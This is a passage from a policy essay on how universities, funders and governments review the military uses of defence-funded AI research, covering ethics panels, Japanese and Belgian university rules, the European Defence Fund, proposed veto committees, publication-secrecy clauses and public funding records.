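Its best example is a project to predict which new chemicals are toxic. The researchers realised while preparing their statement that somebody could use the same algorithm to find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers asked federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists for advice, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel voluntarily. The review had found a real danger early, but nobody involved had a good answer to it, and the panel began to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

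AI conferences have tried ethics review at the end of a project, when the researchers have usually spent the grant and built the system. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023 the organisers of ICLR, another conference, screened 190 papers with ethics flags. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) describes both cases and notes that earlier studies of conference reviews did not examine whether the reviews change research.

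### Why a DoD award is different

Stanford's panel has power over researchers because HAI agreed to wait for its review before funding them. HAI can spend the money from a rejected project on another one at Stanford, but if a university turns down a DARPA award, DARPA keeps the money and can give it to a competitor. The university also loses the part of the award that would have helped pay for its buildings and administration.

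A university can still refuse, because it normally has to sign the agreement before its researchers can receive the money. But it would find it harder to ask for changes to the project, the milder approach that Stanford prefers. The tutoring team could simply agree to assume that a teacher would be in the room. A team with a DARPA award may have promised particular tests and results, and would need DARPA's consent to change them. If a university panel wanted a SABER team to leave out attacks on one kind of vehicle, it would in effect have to negotiate with the DoD through the team's professor.

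A review of one to two weeks would fit within the 30 days that DARPA has in mind for AI Forge subcontracts, if a panel were ready to meet. A review before the university applies would be better still, because the university would lose least by refusing then. It could, for example, ask every AI Forge team for a Stanford-style statement before giving the team the letter of endorsement it needs. This would not cover a professor who joins AICRAFT as a private consultant.

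A government funder could also impose the condition itself. In the 2024 letter, the Stanford group urged the NSF to ask reviewers how a project might harm society, and to recruit extra reviewers who could judge the answers. The NSF could raise the same question with AI Forge's governing council, but DARPA leads the council, so it would be judging whether its own military purposes were harmful.

### Japan asks where the money comes from

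The Science Council of Japan, the national body that represents scientists, asked universities to review military research. It had declared in 1950 and 1967 that scientists should not do research for war or military purposes. In 2015 the defence ministry's procurement agency began offering grants for basic research, open to universities. The Council responded in March 2017 with a *Statement on Research for Military Security*, which reaffirmed the two declarations. The statement criticised the new programme because agency officials would oversee the progress of the research, which the Council considered too much government intervention.

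The Council asked each university to set up a procedure for reviewing, on technical and ethical grounds, any research that might count as military. It reasoned that people can use results for military purposes whatever the researcher intended, so universities should carefully check who is funding the work before it begins. A committee can usually identify the funder, but predicting how an army will use a discovery is much harder.

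The Council's advice was not binding. Some universities ruled out applications to the programme, while others chose to judge them individually. If a university has to submit the application or sign the agreement, its decision binds the researcher.

In 2016, an engineer at Hokkaido University won money from the programme to study how small bubbles reduce the friction between a ship's hull and the water. The university gave up the award in 2018, before the project was due to end, and cited the Council's statement. The case shows that an institution can enforce a rule about funding even after the money has started to arrive. It also shows that such a rule can block funding for research with civilian uses, since lower friction would save fuel on ferries as well as warships.

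The University of Tsukuba adopted a policy against military research in 2018, but the following year it won one of the programme's large awards for work it considered basic research. Hokkaido's bubble research could surely have qualified as basic research too. Universities that write and interpret their own rules can reach opposite decisions on similar projects.

The fall in university applications is limited evidence of the Council's influence, because most of it came before the Council issued its statement in 2017. Applications fell from 58 in 2015 to 23 in 2016 and 12 in 2018, even though the government greatly increased the programme's budget. The debate that led to the statement may have put some researchers off, and so may the low chance of winning funding in the first round. Applications later recovered to 44 in 2024 and appear to have passed 100 in 2025.

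In the meantime, university researchers had become shorter of money. In 2022 the Council's president, Takaaki Kajita, told the government that research with both civilian and military uses could no longer simply be separated from other research. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to replace the Council, which was part of the state, with a separate corporation from October 2026. The universities' own rules do not end with the old Council, but its successor may be less willing to defend the 2017 statement.

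### Flemish committees for military use

KU Leuven, in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, has an ethics committee for dual use, military use and misuse of research. Universities in the region distinguish the three. Dual use means civilian research could also have a military application, military use means the research is meant for armed forces, and misuse means somebody could use the results for a harmful purpose such as terrorism. The distinction is useful because a weapon that works as intended for the army that paid for it is not misuse, so a panel that asked only about misuse could overlook it.

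Ghent University reviews the military consequences of research together with human rights. Its committee on human rights policy and dual-use research can consider a partner's record as well as the technology. The committee advises the university's leadership, which makes the decision. In May 2024, after the committee had examined partners' involvement in human rights violations, the university announced that it would end cooperation with all Israeli universities and research institutions. Ending joint European projects was harder because other institutions had signed the same agreements.

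Ghent's decision was about institutions, so the committee did not need to predict how anyone would use a particular algorithm. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often either university has refused a project because of the technology itself. Committees usually advise researchers in confidence, and a researcher who expects a refusal may never apply.

### The European Defence Fund reviews its own proposals

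The European Defence Fund has about €8 billion for defence research and development between 2021 and 2027. Its founding law, Regulation 2021/697, makes ethics review a condition of funding. Applicants assess the ethical issues in their own project. The European Commission then screens the proposal before signing the funding agreement, with help from independent experts, including experts in defence ethics. Serious or complex cases may need a fuller assessment. The Commission must write any conditions on sensitive work into the agreement and reject proposals that are not ethically acceptable.

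This closely resembles the review in the EU's civilian research programmes. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, after which two or more outside experts screened many of the proposals and referred the difficult ones for deeper assessment. Like the Stanford panel, the Commission reviews projects before they receive funding, so it can withhold the money. On paper, the defence review is stricter than Stanford's, because the law requires the Commission to reject unacceptable projects, while Stanford's rules allow HAI to ignore its panel.

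The fund also excludes some categories of project. It may not support weapons that international law prohibits, or lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. It may pay for defences against such autonomous weapons. A reviewer can apply this rule with little forecasting, because a proposal for such a weapon would have to describe it. But the rule would not obviously cover a project that improved object recognition for many kinds of military equipment, some of which might later operate without a person in charge.

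The Commission is also in an awkward position because it runs the fund to strengthen Europe's defence industry and decides whether the fund's projects are ethical. Its experts check the projects against the law and established ethical principles, but it is not their job to decide whether Europe should have more weapons.

| Review | Who decides | What triggers it | Whether a refusal binds | What it has ruled out |
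|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | HAI, on the panel's advice | HAI wants to fund the project | Only if HAI accepts the advice, and only for that grant | Nothing among the first 41 proposals |
| Japanese universities | Each university | Usually defence funding or an apparent military purpose | Yes, if the university has to apply or sign | Hokkaido's ship project, after it had begun |
| Ghent University | The university's leadership, on a committee's advice | A partner's human rights record, or possible military use | Yes, once the leadership accepts the advice | Cooperation with Israeli institutions |
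| European Defence Fund | The European Commission, with outside experts | The Commission is considering the proposal for funding | Yes, for the fund's money | Certain autonomous weapons, by law |

### Proposals for review boards and vetoes

No equivalent of these military reviews applies across US universities, but researchers have proposed several. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, based her proposal mainly on institutional biosafety committees, which oversee genetic research. Their advantage is that researchers can usually tell from a list how much review an experiment needs. Some experiments are exempt, and others need the committee's approval before they start. A few, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on, have also needed approval from the director of the National Institutes of Health.

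Jordan would similarly sort AI research into four risk groups. A program that predicts how someone will play a game would be in the lowest, and projects in higher groups would get more scrutiny. Local committees could refer the most dangerous projects to a federal one, which Congress would have to create. She also wanted a public registry of projects, like those for clinical trials, and a short statement of principles to guide the committees. The committees would consider only narrow questions about harm from specific projects, not whether AI research is worthwhile, and would not oversee basic research with only a hypothetical connection to AI.

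The comparison with biology has limits. Biologists can often measure how infectious a microbe is and find out whether a vaccine exists. A tool that explains why a model misidentified a vehicle has no comparable property that would place it in a risk group. Most of the danger depends on who has the tool, since it might help a hospital check its scanner or an army improve a missile.

Jordan's committees would consider research with defence implications, but their decisions could either restrict military research or favour it. She counts harm to "the national security infrastructure" among the risks to be judged. A committee might therefore delay a study of flaws in American military vehicles because an enemy could exploit them, but approve a project to make the same vehicles more lethal. Biosafety policy already works roughly like this, because its rules on dual-use research cover misuse that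 threatens public safety or national security.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) made a more modest proposal in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. Many universities train researchers in the ethics of taking industry money and have administrators oversee it, partly to prevent bias. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to treat military money with the same caution and to publish clear rules on which military projects are acceptable, but not to give up defence funding altogether. They worry mainly about research that leads quickly to deadlier weapons, and see little threat to academic freedom in defence-funded work unrelated to combat.

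They called this simple to implement, and the paperwork would be. Universities already have offices that ask who is paying for research and whether the sponsor can influence the results. If those offices also asked where a company's money came from, they would find that AE Studio had DARPA funding. But rules on industry funding mainly protect the integrity of the research, and an unbiased study of how to hit a moving target could easily pass them. Judging military consequences would therefore depend almost entirely on the new rules about acceptable projects, which would be much harder to implement.

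In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) proposed extra oversight for military systems that meet two conditions. The system must depend on modern machine learning, with the risks this brings, and the machine learning must contribute to decisions about using lethal force, even if it only advises a human. They meant this as a test for weapons, but a university could use it to choose which projects to review. The review would then cover work on a targeting system, but not most research on making chatbots easier to correct.

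The 2025 paper also recommends that universities and companies declare how they will keep civilian AI research independent, disclose military funding, and let students choose whether to do classified work. It suggests review boards only as an option for institutions to consider, and says the boards should avoid restricting basic research.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that such advice is not enough. They want universities, funders and others to give committees a veto over the use or transfer of research. The veto would apply when there was a credible prospect of military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law. Researchers could appeal, and nobody could punish people for objecting. In one version, a university committee would have at least two academics, one expert in ethics or policy, and two representatives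 of communities that the technology might harm. The representatives would have as much say as the experts, and the committee would have to publish its decisions.

A small mathematical model accompanies the proposal. It divides responsibility for stopping a harmful project equally among *n* actors and gives each additional actor a probability α of cooperating. The enforceable share of responsibility is then α^(*n*−1)/*n*, or about 13 percent with the default values of six actors and a probability of 0.95. With a veto, the model sets this share to 100 percent.

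In another part of the model, institutions compete for military money. Each gains more from accepting it when the others hold back, and with the default values they all settle at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A veto raises this to whatever level the rules require. The model makes the argument clear but is not evidence for it, because it assumes that a veto works perfectly. A real committee might approve almost everything, or the university president might ignore it.

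The trigger, credible military integration, would also apply to every SABER project, since DARPA is paying for that integration. A committee that applied the trigger literally would reject all of them, including tests that might stop a vehicle from firing on civilians. If the committee made exceptions, it would need a rule for telling good military research from bad, and the proposal does not supply one.

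### Foresight, income and academic freedom

Reviewers cannot know what an army will do with a method in ten years. Stanford's panels identified possible misuse in most projects, but it takes little foresight to say that somebody might misuse a model. Safety research is even harder to judge, because reviewers may correctly predict that the DoD will use a more reliable vision system without knowing whether its use will save lives.

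In many cases, though, a board can avoid long-range prediction. DARPA says openly that SABER is about battlefield systems. A Japanese university can ask who is paying, Ghent can ask what a partner is doing now, and the European Defence Fund can exclude a weapon because of its type. These judgements are cruder than a forecast, as Hokkaido's ship project shows, but they rest on facts that exist when the researchers apply. Jordan's risk groups and the two conditions for weapons would let boards draw somewhat finer distinctions. These approaches don't help much with a basic research award for combining machine learning with logical rules, where the eventual use is still open, and a sensible board would probably let most such work proceed.

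To reduce the need for prediction, Sahoo and colleagues place the veto later, when someone wants to license or deploy the results and the likely use is clearer. This could work for a patented sensor, but it would do little for AI Forge, because once a team releases its code under an open-source licence, the university has no later transfer to veto.

A board may also be reluctant to reject projects that bring its employer money. Stanford faced a milder version of this problem among colleagues, and kept the first round of comments anonymous to protect panellists' working relationships. The proposal to oversee military funding like industry funding is particularly vulnerable because it relies on administrators whose university keeps part of each award. Public rules and disclosure would at least let outsiders see when a university made an exception for a large award.

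IRBs have the same conflict of interest but can still reject profitable studies. One reason is that a university without a working IRB can lose its federal funding for research on human subjects. Universities face no similar penalty for failing to review military research. Sahoo and colleagues would create one by having funders require a veto committee, though they expect some universities to comply in name only. A civilian agency might conceivably agree to this, but the DoD has little reason to penalise universities for accepting its projects too readily.

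Outside members would help. Biosafety committees must have at least two, and the European Defence Fund brings in experts who do not work for the applicants. Jordan's federal committee would move the hardest cases from the university to the government, which is itself the customer for defence research. Representatives of affected communities would be more independent of both, but somebody would still have to choose them, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile groups could capture a committee.

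Defenders of academic freedom object that a board could stop a professor's work because of what other people might do with it. The usual reply is that freedom of research does not include a right to any particular sponsor's money. Hokkaido's engineer, for example, could still study bubbles if someone else paid. This reply is convincing when other funding is available, but less so in fields that depend heavily on defence agencies, where refusing their money may amount to ending the research.

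Supporters of review also argue that military funding can itself restrict academic freedom. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that closer ties with defence institutions can affect what researchers publish, whom they hire and which foreign colleagues they work with. The Science Council of Japan had a similar worry about officials overseeing projects. On this view, a review board protects researchers by examining the terms of funding before they sign. The argument is weaker for an ordinary grant that leaves researchers free to publish.

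A board's threat to academic freedom depends largely on its power. Stanford's panel supported every project in its first year, so it hardly threatens academic freedom, but nobody knows whether it would stop a dangerous project. A veto would be more effective but easier to abuse, so it would need published criteria and a right of appeal. Professors don't necessarily have those protections now. When two teams want to submit their university's one AI Forge abstract, an administrator already has to reject one and need not explain why.

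## Do university rules on secrecy and publication work as a check?

American universities have no general system for judging the military consequences of research, but someone at each university has to read a research agreement before the university signs it. A contracts office, often part of the sponsored-programmes office, usually does this. Its staff check, among other things, whether the researchers will be free to publish and whether foreign students can take part, but they don't judge whether the project is ethical. If the terms are unacceptable, the university can turn down a defence award even when no ethics board would see it.

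Universities have used this power successfully. In 2006 MIT refused a $6.9 million Army grant to study chemical agents because the Army wanted secrecy. MIT argued that the work was fundamental research, which had to be shared to be of value, and the Army backed down, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Universities Balking at Federal Contract Secrecy Provisions* (2006). An IRB would have had no say over those terms. But MIT objected only to the secrecy, not to studying chemical agents for the Army.

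### The fundamental research exclusion

The rule that MIT relied on came out of a dispute in the early 1980s. American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring technology through universities, and began using export controls to restrict scientific meetings and papers. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that a lot of technology was leaking, but very little of it through universities. Two years later the DoD proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict some publications. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House that their universities would refuse to do sensitive but unclassified research under those terms, according to *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), the report of an MIT faculty committee.

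The Reagan administration largely gave the universities what they wanted in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control of such results, the government must classify them. It may not otherwise restrict how researchers conduct or report federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

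This definition depends on whether researchers are free to publish their results, whatever the purpose of the work. It includes applied research, so it is broader than the DoD's budget category for basic research, and it can also cover projects intended for the armed forces.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article published at the time, called the directive's exception for statutes a loophole that let the administration reassert control. The most important of these statutes for universities are the export-control laws, under which explaining certain technology to a foreign student in the United States can count as exporting it. Information from fundamental research is generally exempt under what universities call the fundamental research exclusion. A university that loses this exemption may need a government licence before a foreign doctoral student can join a project, and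 mistakes can be crimes. Universities therefore have a strong practical reason to reject secrecy, even if nobody there objects to the work on moral grounds.

A sponsor can also restrict research without classifying it. It can treat some material, such as technical details of military equipment, as controlled unclassified information (CUI). It can also require prepublication review, which lets it read a paper before the researchers publish it. Often the sponsor only gets a few weeks to find its own confidential information or apply for a patent, and most universities accept this. In an older survey by the federal audit agency, GAO's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*, 94.4 percent of 160 institutions let sponsors delay publication to check for proprietary information. A stricter kind of review requires researchers to get the sponsor's permission to publish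 at all.

Some standard contract clauses impose the strong form. *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, warns about a DoD clause on disclosure of information that many of the department's agencies routinely include. The university treats a project involving export-controlled or similar defence information as restricted unless the contracting officer approves release or certifies in writing that the research is fundamental. *Objectionable Clauses*, from the University of Texas at San Antonio, lists another clause, for data the government wants for internal use. It requires a contractor to get written permission before releasing any data first produced under the contract.

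Universities encountered such terms often enough that two of their associations, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations, set up a task force to collect cases. It gathered them from 20 institutions between August 2003 and February 2004. Norris, in *Restrictions on Research Awards*, reported 138 awards with restrictive terms. Of these, 105 would have limited publication, 47 of them through the DoD's disclosure clause, and most of the other 33 restricted foreign nationals. The task force also recorded whether each university had accepted the terms, negotiated new ones, rejected the award or was still negotiating (Hardy and McKeown 2008, *Troublesome Clauses*).

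A second survey found that DoD agencies and contractors were still adding such clauses to fundamental research, according to AAU (2008). The survey helped prompt a memo from John Young, a senior DoD official, telling the department's agencies that they could not do this. His successor, Ashton Carter, later sent an almost identical memo, and the Federation of American Scientists said it was not clear why the department needed another one. One plausible explanation is that contracting officers kept using their standard clauses. If so, a university could not count on the DoD to follow its own policy, and needed staff who would notice when it didn't.

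### Checking a call at Brown University

Brown University's *Guidance on Preserving the Fundamental Research Exclusion* explains what such staff look for. Suppose a computer scientist at Brown wants DoD money to test attacks on the vision system of a military vehicle. Brown recommends checking the DoD's call for proposals for references to six things:

- export controls
- security restrictions
- restrictions on foreign nationals
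- restrictions on publication
- government-furnished information, meaning material that the DoD would supply
- CUI

None of these automatically rules the project out. For example, the DoD might only want to supply footage from the vehicle's cameras. Brown can sometimes accept export-controlled material for use in fundamental research, as long as the results stay open. But it prohibits non-fundamental research that falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology.

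The project can lose the exclusion if Brown or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and attaches specific controls on who may see or share the results. Signing a clause that requires the DoD's permission to publish would probably be enough to lose it, even if the DoD then approved every paper.

If the terms look acceptable, the researchers must add standard wording to the full proposal to preserve the exclusion. When another organisation holds the main award, as Riverside Research does in AI Forge, the wording goes into Brown's letter of support to that organisation. Brown does not require the wording in early white papers or letters of intent.

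Equipment that researchers build or modify with DoD money may fall under ITAR even if the research is fundamental, unless the agreement identifies it as for both civil and military use. Brown therefore strongly recommends that proposals highlight possible civil uses or state that the equipment has both civil and military uses, but it tells researchers not to claim a civil use that does not exist. Researchers still have a legal reason to emphasise civil uses in the same documents that a reviewer might later read to find out what the project is for.

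Brown University gives military awards extra oversight because they often involve export-control laws, according to its web page *Engaging in Military-Sponsored Research*. If the DoD agreed to open publication and participation, this check would give Brown no reason to refuse the vehicle project, even if the researchers wanted to make the vehicle better at finding targets.

### Carnegie Mellon's separate units

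Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) confines restricted research to "semi-autonomous units" that are not attached to any academic department. Research is restricted if it is classified or requires researchers to delay publication by more than six months. One of the units is the Software Engineering Institute, which the DoD sponsors and whose work includes AI engineering, according to Higher Ed Dive.

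Professors can do restricted research with these units only as consultants or while on formal leave from their departments. Students may occasionally work there but cannot earn academic credit for restricted work. The university ignores such work when it decides on promotions, so a young professor has a good reason to avoid it.

The sponsored research office reviews every proposal and contract. It refers any that break the policy to the University Research Council, which advises the provost on what to do. The council also reports each year to the faculty and student senates on the nature and impact of the university's restricted research. Where it is unclear how the policy applies, the university weighs the knowledge a project might produce and share against the damage it might do to an open research environment, but does not consider the people a weapon might harm.

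The policy has not kept Carnegie Mellon from depending heavily on defence money. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, report that 42 percent of the university's research funding comes from the DoD. Their source is *State of the University*, a presentation by the university's president (Jahanian, 2023), which shows that the DoD provided $199 million of the $466 million spent on research in fiscal year 2022. That total includes the Software Engineering Institute, so the DoD's share in ordinary academic departments could be considerably lower.

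Other universities have different rules. According to its *Classified or Sensitive Research*, the University of Louisville usually declines limits on publication but may accept them if, for example, they cover only a small part of the results. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* prohibits such limits except in listed circumstances. Chan and colleagues found that MIT's provost had approved no exceptions for classified or otherwise restricted research on campus since 1975. A DoD agency that MIT turns away can therefore look for a university with looser rules.

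Researchers can also get around a strict rule. In 1966 Frederick Terman of Stanford pointed out that Harvard had publicly banned classified research but let its professors do it as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, quotes him as adding that some would call this hypocrisy and others expediency. Similarly, a contracts office may never read the agreements of academics who take part in AICRAFT as private consultants. The MIT committee also worried about informal understandings with sponsors that go beyond the written contract, because a contracts office cannot find these by reading the contract.

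### MIT and the Draper Laboratory

The best-known American case of a university giving up military research is MIT's separation from its Instrumentation Laboratory. The laboratory, led by Charles Stark Draper, built the guidance systems for the Apollo moon missions and for several generations of nuclear missiles. Time's *Universities* reported that in fiscal 1969 it and Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's other large defence laboratory, accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million MIT spent on research.

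That year, students and faculty protested against the laboratory's work on Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile that could carry several warheads. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to review both laboratories. Time reported that everyone on the panel thought work on Poseidon, which was past the basic-research stage, was improper for a university laboratory. Most members defended work on vertical-takeoff aircraft because they could also carry passengers between cities, but Noam Chomsky argued that the aircraft would mainly be used to suppress rebellions.

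MIT then barred new work on weapons systems intended for operational use, though it still allowed research on technology with defence applications. This rule restricted the purpose of research, so it went further than a rule about secrecy. A standing committee, informally known as the "Morals Committee", checked the laboratories' proposals against it. The committee's doubts delayed a proposal to design the guidance system for the new Trident I missile.

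In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln Laboratory could comply with the new rule but the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then named after Draper, could not. The Instrumentation Laboratory became an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973. According to the lab's own anniversary history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), the government agreed to transfer all its contracts from MIT to the new corporation. Business continued without interruption, and in 1979 the Navy deployed Trident I with a Draper guidance system. Draper's annual report continued to describe guidance for Air Force and Navy strategic systems as its "principal endeavor", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*.

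So the work moved out of MIT. The separation was costly for the university, which no longer managed the design of nuclear missile guidance but also lost its influence over the laboratory. Morgan and colleagues note that many of the student activists had wanted MIT to keep the laboratories and turn them to peaceful work. After the separation, no MIT committee could hold up the laboratory's proposals as the Morals Committee had held up the Trident proposal. In 2002 Chan and colleagues recommended closer ties with Draper, partly so that MIT professors could use it for classified research that MIT did not allow on campus.

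Some classified research also moved elsewhere when Stanford's faculty senate effectively banned it in 1969. Leslie describes how one laboratory closed and 25 of its staff took $800,000 in contracts to the nearby Stanford Research Institute. Stanford's electronics laboratories had held about $2 million of classified contracts that broke the new rules, so some of the work may have stopped.

Defence research later returned to campus in a more open form. In 2019 MIT and the Air Force set up an AI Accelerator on MIT's main campus, with $15 million from the Air Force, and the Army started an AI task force at Carnegie Mellon. In *The Pentagon's Quest for Academic Intelligence*, Klare (2023) found no serious campus debate about whether such projects were appropriate. This may be partly because the rules adopted after Vietnam were mostly about secrecy, and much AI research can be done openly.

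### Open research with a military purpose

Widder and colleagues argue that research can be basic and open and still serve military ends. They studied the DoD's solicitations, the documents in which it invites researchers to propose projects. Of 46,175 federal solicitations from late 2007 to late 2023, 9,292 came from the DoD, and they kept the 7,187 documents that were in PDF format.

They searched these by keyword and used software to group nearly identical titles, which revealed programmes that the DoD repeats from year to year. They also built a topic model, which sorts passages statistically into themes by which words tend to occur together. They then read selected documents closely, including three long-running series of basic research calls and several DARPA calls on AI.

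The calls for basic research often mentioned military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, funds "blue sky" research without specific applications, but the research must relate to long-term national security needs. The fellowship is also meant to train students for the defence workforce. In a call for basic research at historically Black colleges, the Army suggested that work on laser sensing could support artillery targeting. Widder and colleagues conclude that researchers who want the money learn to think about their problems in the DoD's terms, and that the label "basic" lets them avoid moral questions about how the military will use the results.

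They also found a pattern particularly relevant to safety research, the "one small problem" caveat, in which a call praises a technique, points out that it fails under realistic conditions, and asks researchers to fix it. In 2018 one call criticised the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Two years later another noted that tiny changes in conditions could defeat deep learning, but treated the technique's success as a reason for more research. A 2022 DARPA call described trust as key to the DoD's adoption of autonomous systems. If these calls are typical, the DoD funds research on robustness largely because fragility is an obstacle to using AI in war.

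But the study cannot show how typical they are. Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative rather than comprehensive, and they chose which documents to read closely. They also studied what the DoD asked for, not the awards it made. A professor might add a paragraph about the battlefield to win a grant and then do the research she would have done anyway.

Around 1970, graduate students at Stanford compiled a file of about 100 DoD contracts at the university and compared how the professors and the DoD's contract monitors described the same work. The professors emphasised broad scientific questions, while the DoD emphasised a narrower set of military uses. According to Leslie, the chief scientist of the Army told the students that whether research counted as basic depended on who was looking at it. This evidence from actual awards supports Widder and colleagues' view that the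 two sides can see the same project very differently, although it does not prove that the DoD changed what the professors did.

Defenders of this funding reply that open basic research benefits everyone. A published method for keeping a vision system working in fog could help an ambulance as well as a tank, and foreign scientists can check and improve it. Supporters can also point out that the public has a say in what the money is for. Carnegie Mellon University's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents federal research grants, including the DoD's, as reflecting priorities set by Congress and federal agencies. Defence money also does not necessarily silence critics. Gururaja, who co-wrote the study, acknowledges that military funding partly supported his work, though not this project.

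This is a good argument against treating every DoD grant as weapons research. It is less convincing as an answer to Widder and colleagues, whose main concern is who chooses the research questions. Rules on openness let everyone read the resulting paper, but they don't stop the DoD from choosing the problem, helping to train the students, or applying the result to weapons, which it has the equipment and money to do.

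### Secret safety tests

Secrecy is a particular problem for evaluation. Suppose a contractor reports that a military vehicle's vision system recognised people in 98 percent of its tests. To judge that figure, an outsider would need to know how far away the people were, what the weather was like, and whether the developers had already seen the test images. If the contractor withholds the tasks, outsiders cannot tell whether the test was too easy, and if it also withholds the results, they cannot tell whether the system passed. Carnegie Mellon University notes in its policy that the government may limit access to the data needed to verify classified research.

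However, full publication could get people killed. If researchers discover that a printed pattern makes the vehicle overlook an enemy soldier and publish the pattern, the enemy could use it to avoid detection. Developers of language models also have reason to keep test questions private, because a model trained on the answers could pass without being any safer.

Software security researchers often handle a similar problem by giving a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. This may not work as well for military equipment, because an army could need years to repair every vehicle. Under Carnegie Mellon's policy, a delay of more than six months would make the work restricted research, so the university would have to move it to one of its semi-autonomous units or refuse it.

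The researchers could instead publish their general method and demonstrate it on a publicly available model, while giving the results for the real vehicle only to the DoD. Other scientists could then check the method, and attackers would learn less about the vehicle. The public would still not know whether the vehicle was safe. Independent experts with security clearances could examine the full results, but the DoD would have to give them access, and everyone else would have to trust their judgement.

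Rules on secrecy can block safety research at universities while allowing weapons research. For example, a university may accept an open project to improve a targeting system but refuse a secret test of whether the same system mistakes civilians for soldiers. If a contractor did the test instead, under the clause for data that the government wants for internal use, the contractor would need the DoD's written permission to release the results.

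## What can the public find out about defence-funded AI work?

When a contractor needs the DoD's permission to release its results, outsiders may still be able to find out that the DoD paid for the work. The records are scattered, though, and most give the recipient and the amount but not the terms. The terms matter because there may be few other rules. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly make the rules for military AI in their contracts. If she is right, the public needs access to the contracts to see those rules.

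### What each record shows

| Source | What it shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitations | The problem the DoD wants solved, often with the military reason | Who won, and what they agreed to do |
| Award databases | The recipient, amount, dates and a short description | The agreement itself, including any limits on publication or use |
| Subaward reports | Organisations that the main recipient pays, above a threshold | Small payments, and money that those organisations pass on |
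| Funding acknowledgements in papers | Who paid for published work, often with an award number | Projects that produced no paper, and the funder's reasons |
| University registers | Awards that the university itself signed | Private consulting, and sometimes the original source of the money |
| Freedom of information requests | The documents, if the agency finds and releases them | Whatever the agency blacks out |

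The main public database of federal awards is USAspending.gov, which grew out of a 2006 transparency law. DoD contracts appear there after a 90-day delay. An entry may describe years of work in one line, so a reader usually needs the solicitation as well to understand why the DoD wanted the work.

The DoD can also remove public contract records. Poulson, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, found that public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts had disappeared, including a $142 million contract for Project Maven, which uses AI to interpret drone and satellite footage. Ten days after he asked about the deletions, a defence official justified them by citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules. The absence of a public record is therefore weak evidence that the DoD did not fund a project.

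Other transaction agreements are harder to trace than ordinary contracts. USAspending has historically left them out, although the DoD enters many of them in the government's separate procurement data system. Federal law also lets the DoD refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for proposals, business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence for these agreements. This protection lasts for five years after the DoD receives the material.

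Holders of federal grants must report each subaward of $30,000 or more, and contractors must report subcontracts above a similar threshold. They only have to report organisations they pay directly. If a university receives a subaward and passes part of it to a second university, the second university does not appear in the reports.

An AI Forge venture, at $750,000 or more, is far above the reporting threshold. Riverside Research would have to report each university it pays if its agreement with DARPA is an ordinary grant or contract. If it is an other transaction agreement, whether Riverside has to report may depend on what it negotiated with DARPA. AICRAFT's $1,000 stipend is far below the threshold under any kind of agreement, so no database would list the academics who took part.

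If one of those academics published a paper, its acknowledgements might name DARPA, or only AE Studio, depending on the agreement and how careful she was. Either way, the public would see them only after she had finished the research.

The DoD does not have to fill these gaps by publishing its own list. Civilian agencies publish annual inventories of how they use AI, but the DoD was exempt in 2024, according to FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*. Even if the DoD published an inventory, it would cover the systems the department uses, which may be years removed from the research it funds.

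### Counting defence research at UC Irvine

In March 2026 New University, a student newspaper at the University of California, Irvine, tried to establish how much defence research the university does. Its article *Inside UC Irvine’s growing ties to defense-funded research* cited the Defense Technical Information Center's records of DoD research, which showed that since 2016 the university had received 79 grants in engineering, worth just under $65 million, and 16 in computer science, worth just over $20 million. The university's Office of Research gave the newspaper higher counts of about 1,060 agreements in its DoD category and 124 projects that the DoD funded directly.

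All of these figures could be right. The 95 grants in the database cover only two fields, so they exclude physics and medicine, and probably also contracts and money that came through a company. The 1,060 agreements include grants, contracts, cooperative agreements and subcontracts, so they could include an agreement under which Northrop Grumman pays a professor out of its own DoD contract. One long project could also account for several agreements. The figure of 124 is for projects instead of agreements and excludes indirect funding. It may also cover only current projects, since the newspaper printed no dates for either of the university's numbers.

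Subtracting 124 from 1,060 gives the number of agreements that brought in defence money indirectly (936) only if each direct project had exactly one agreement and both counts covered the same years.

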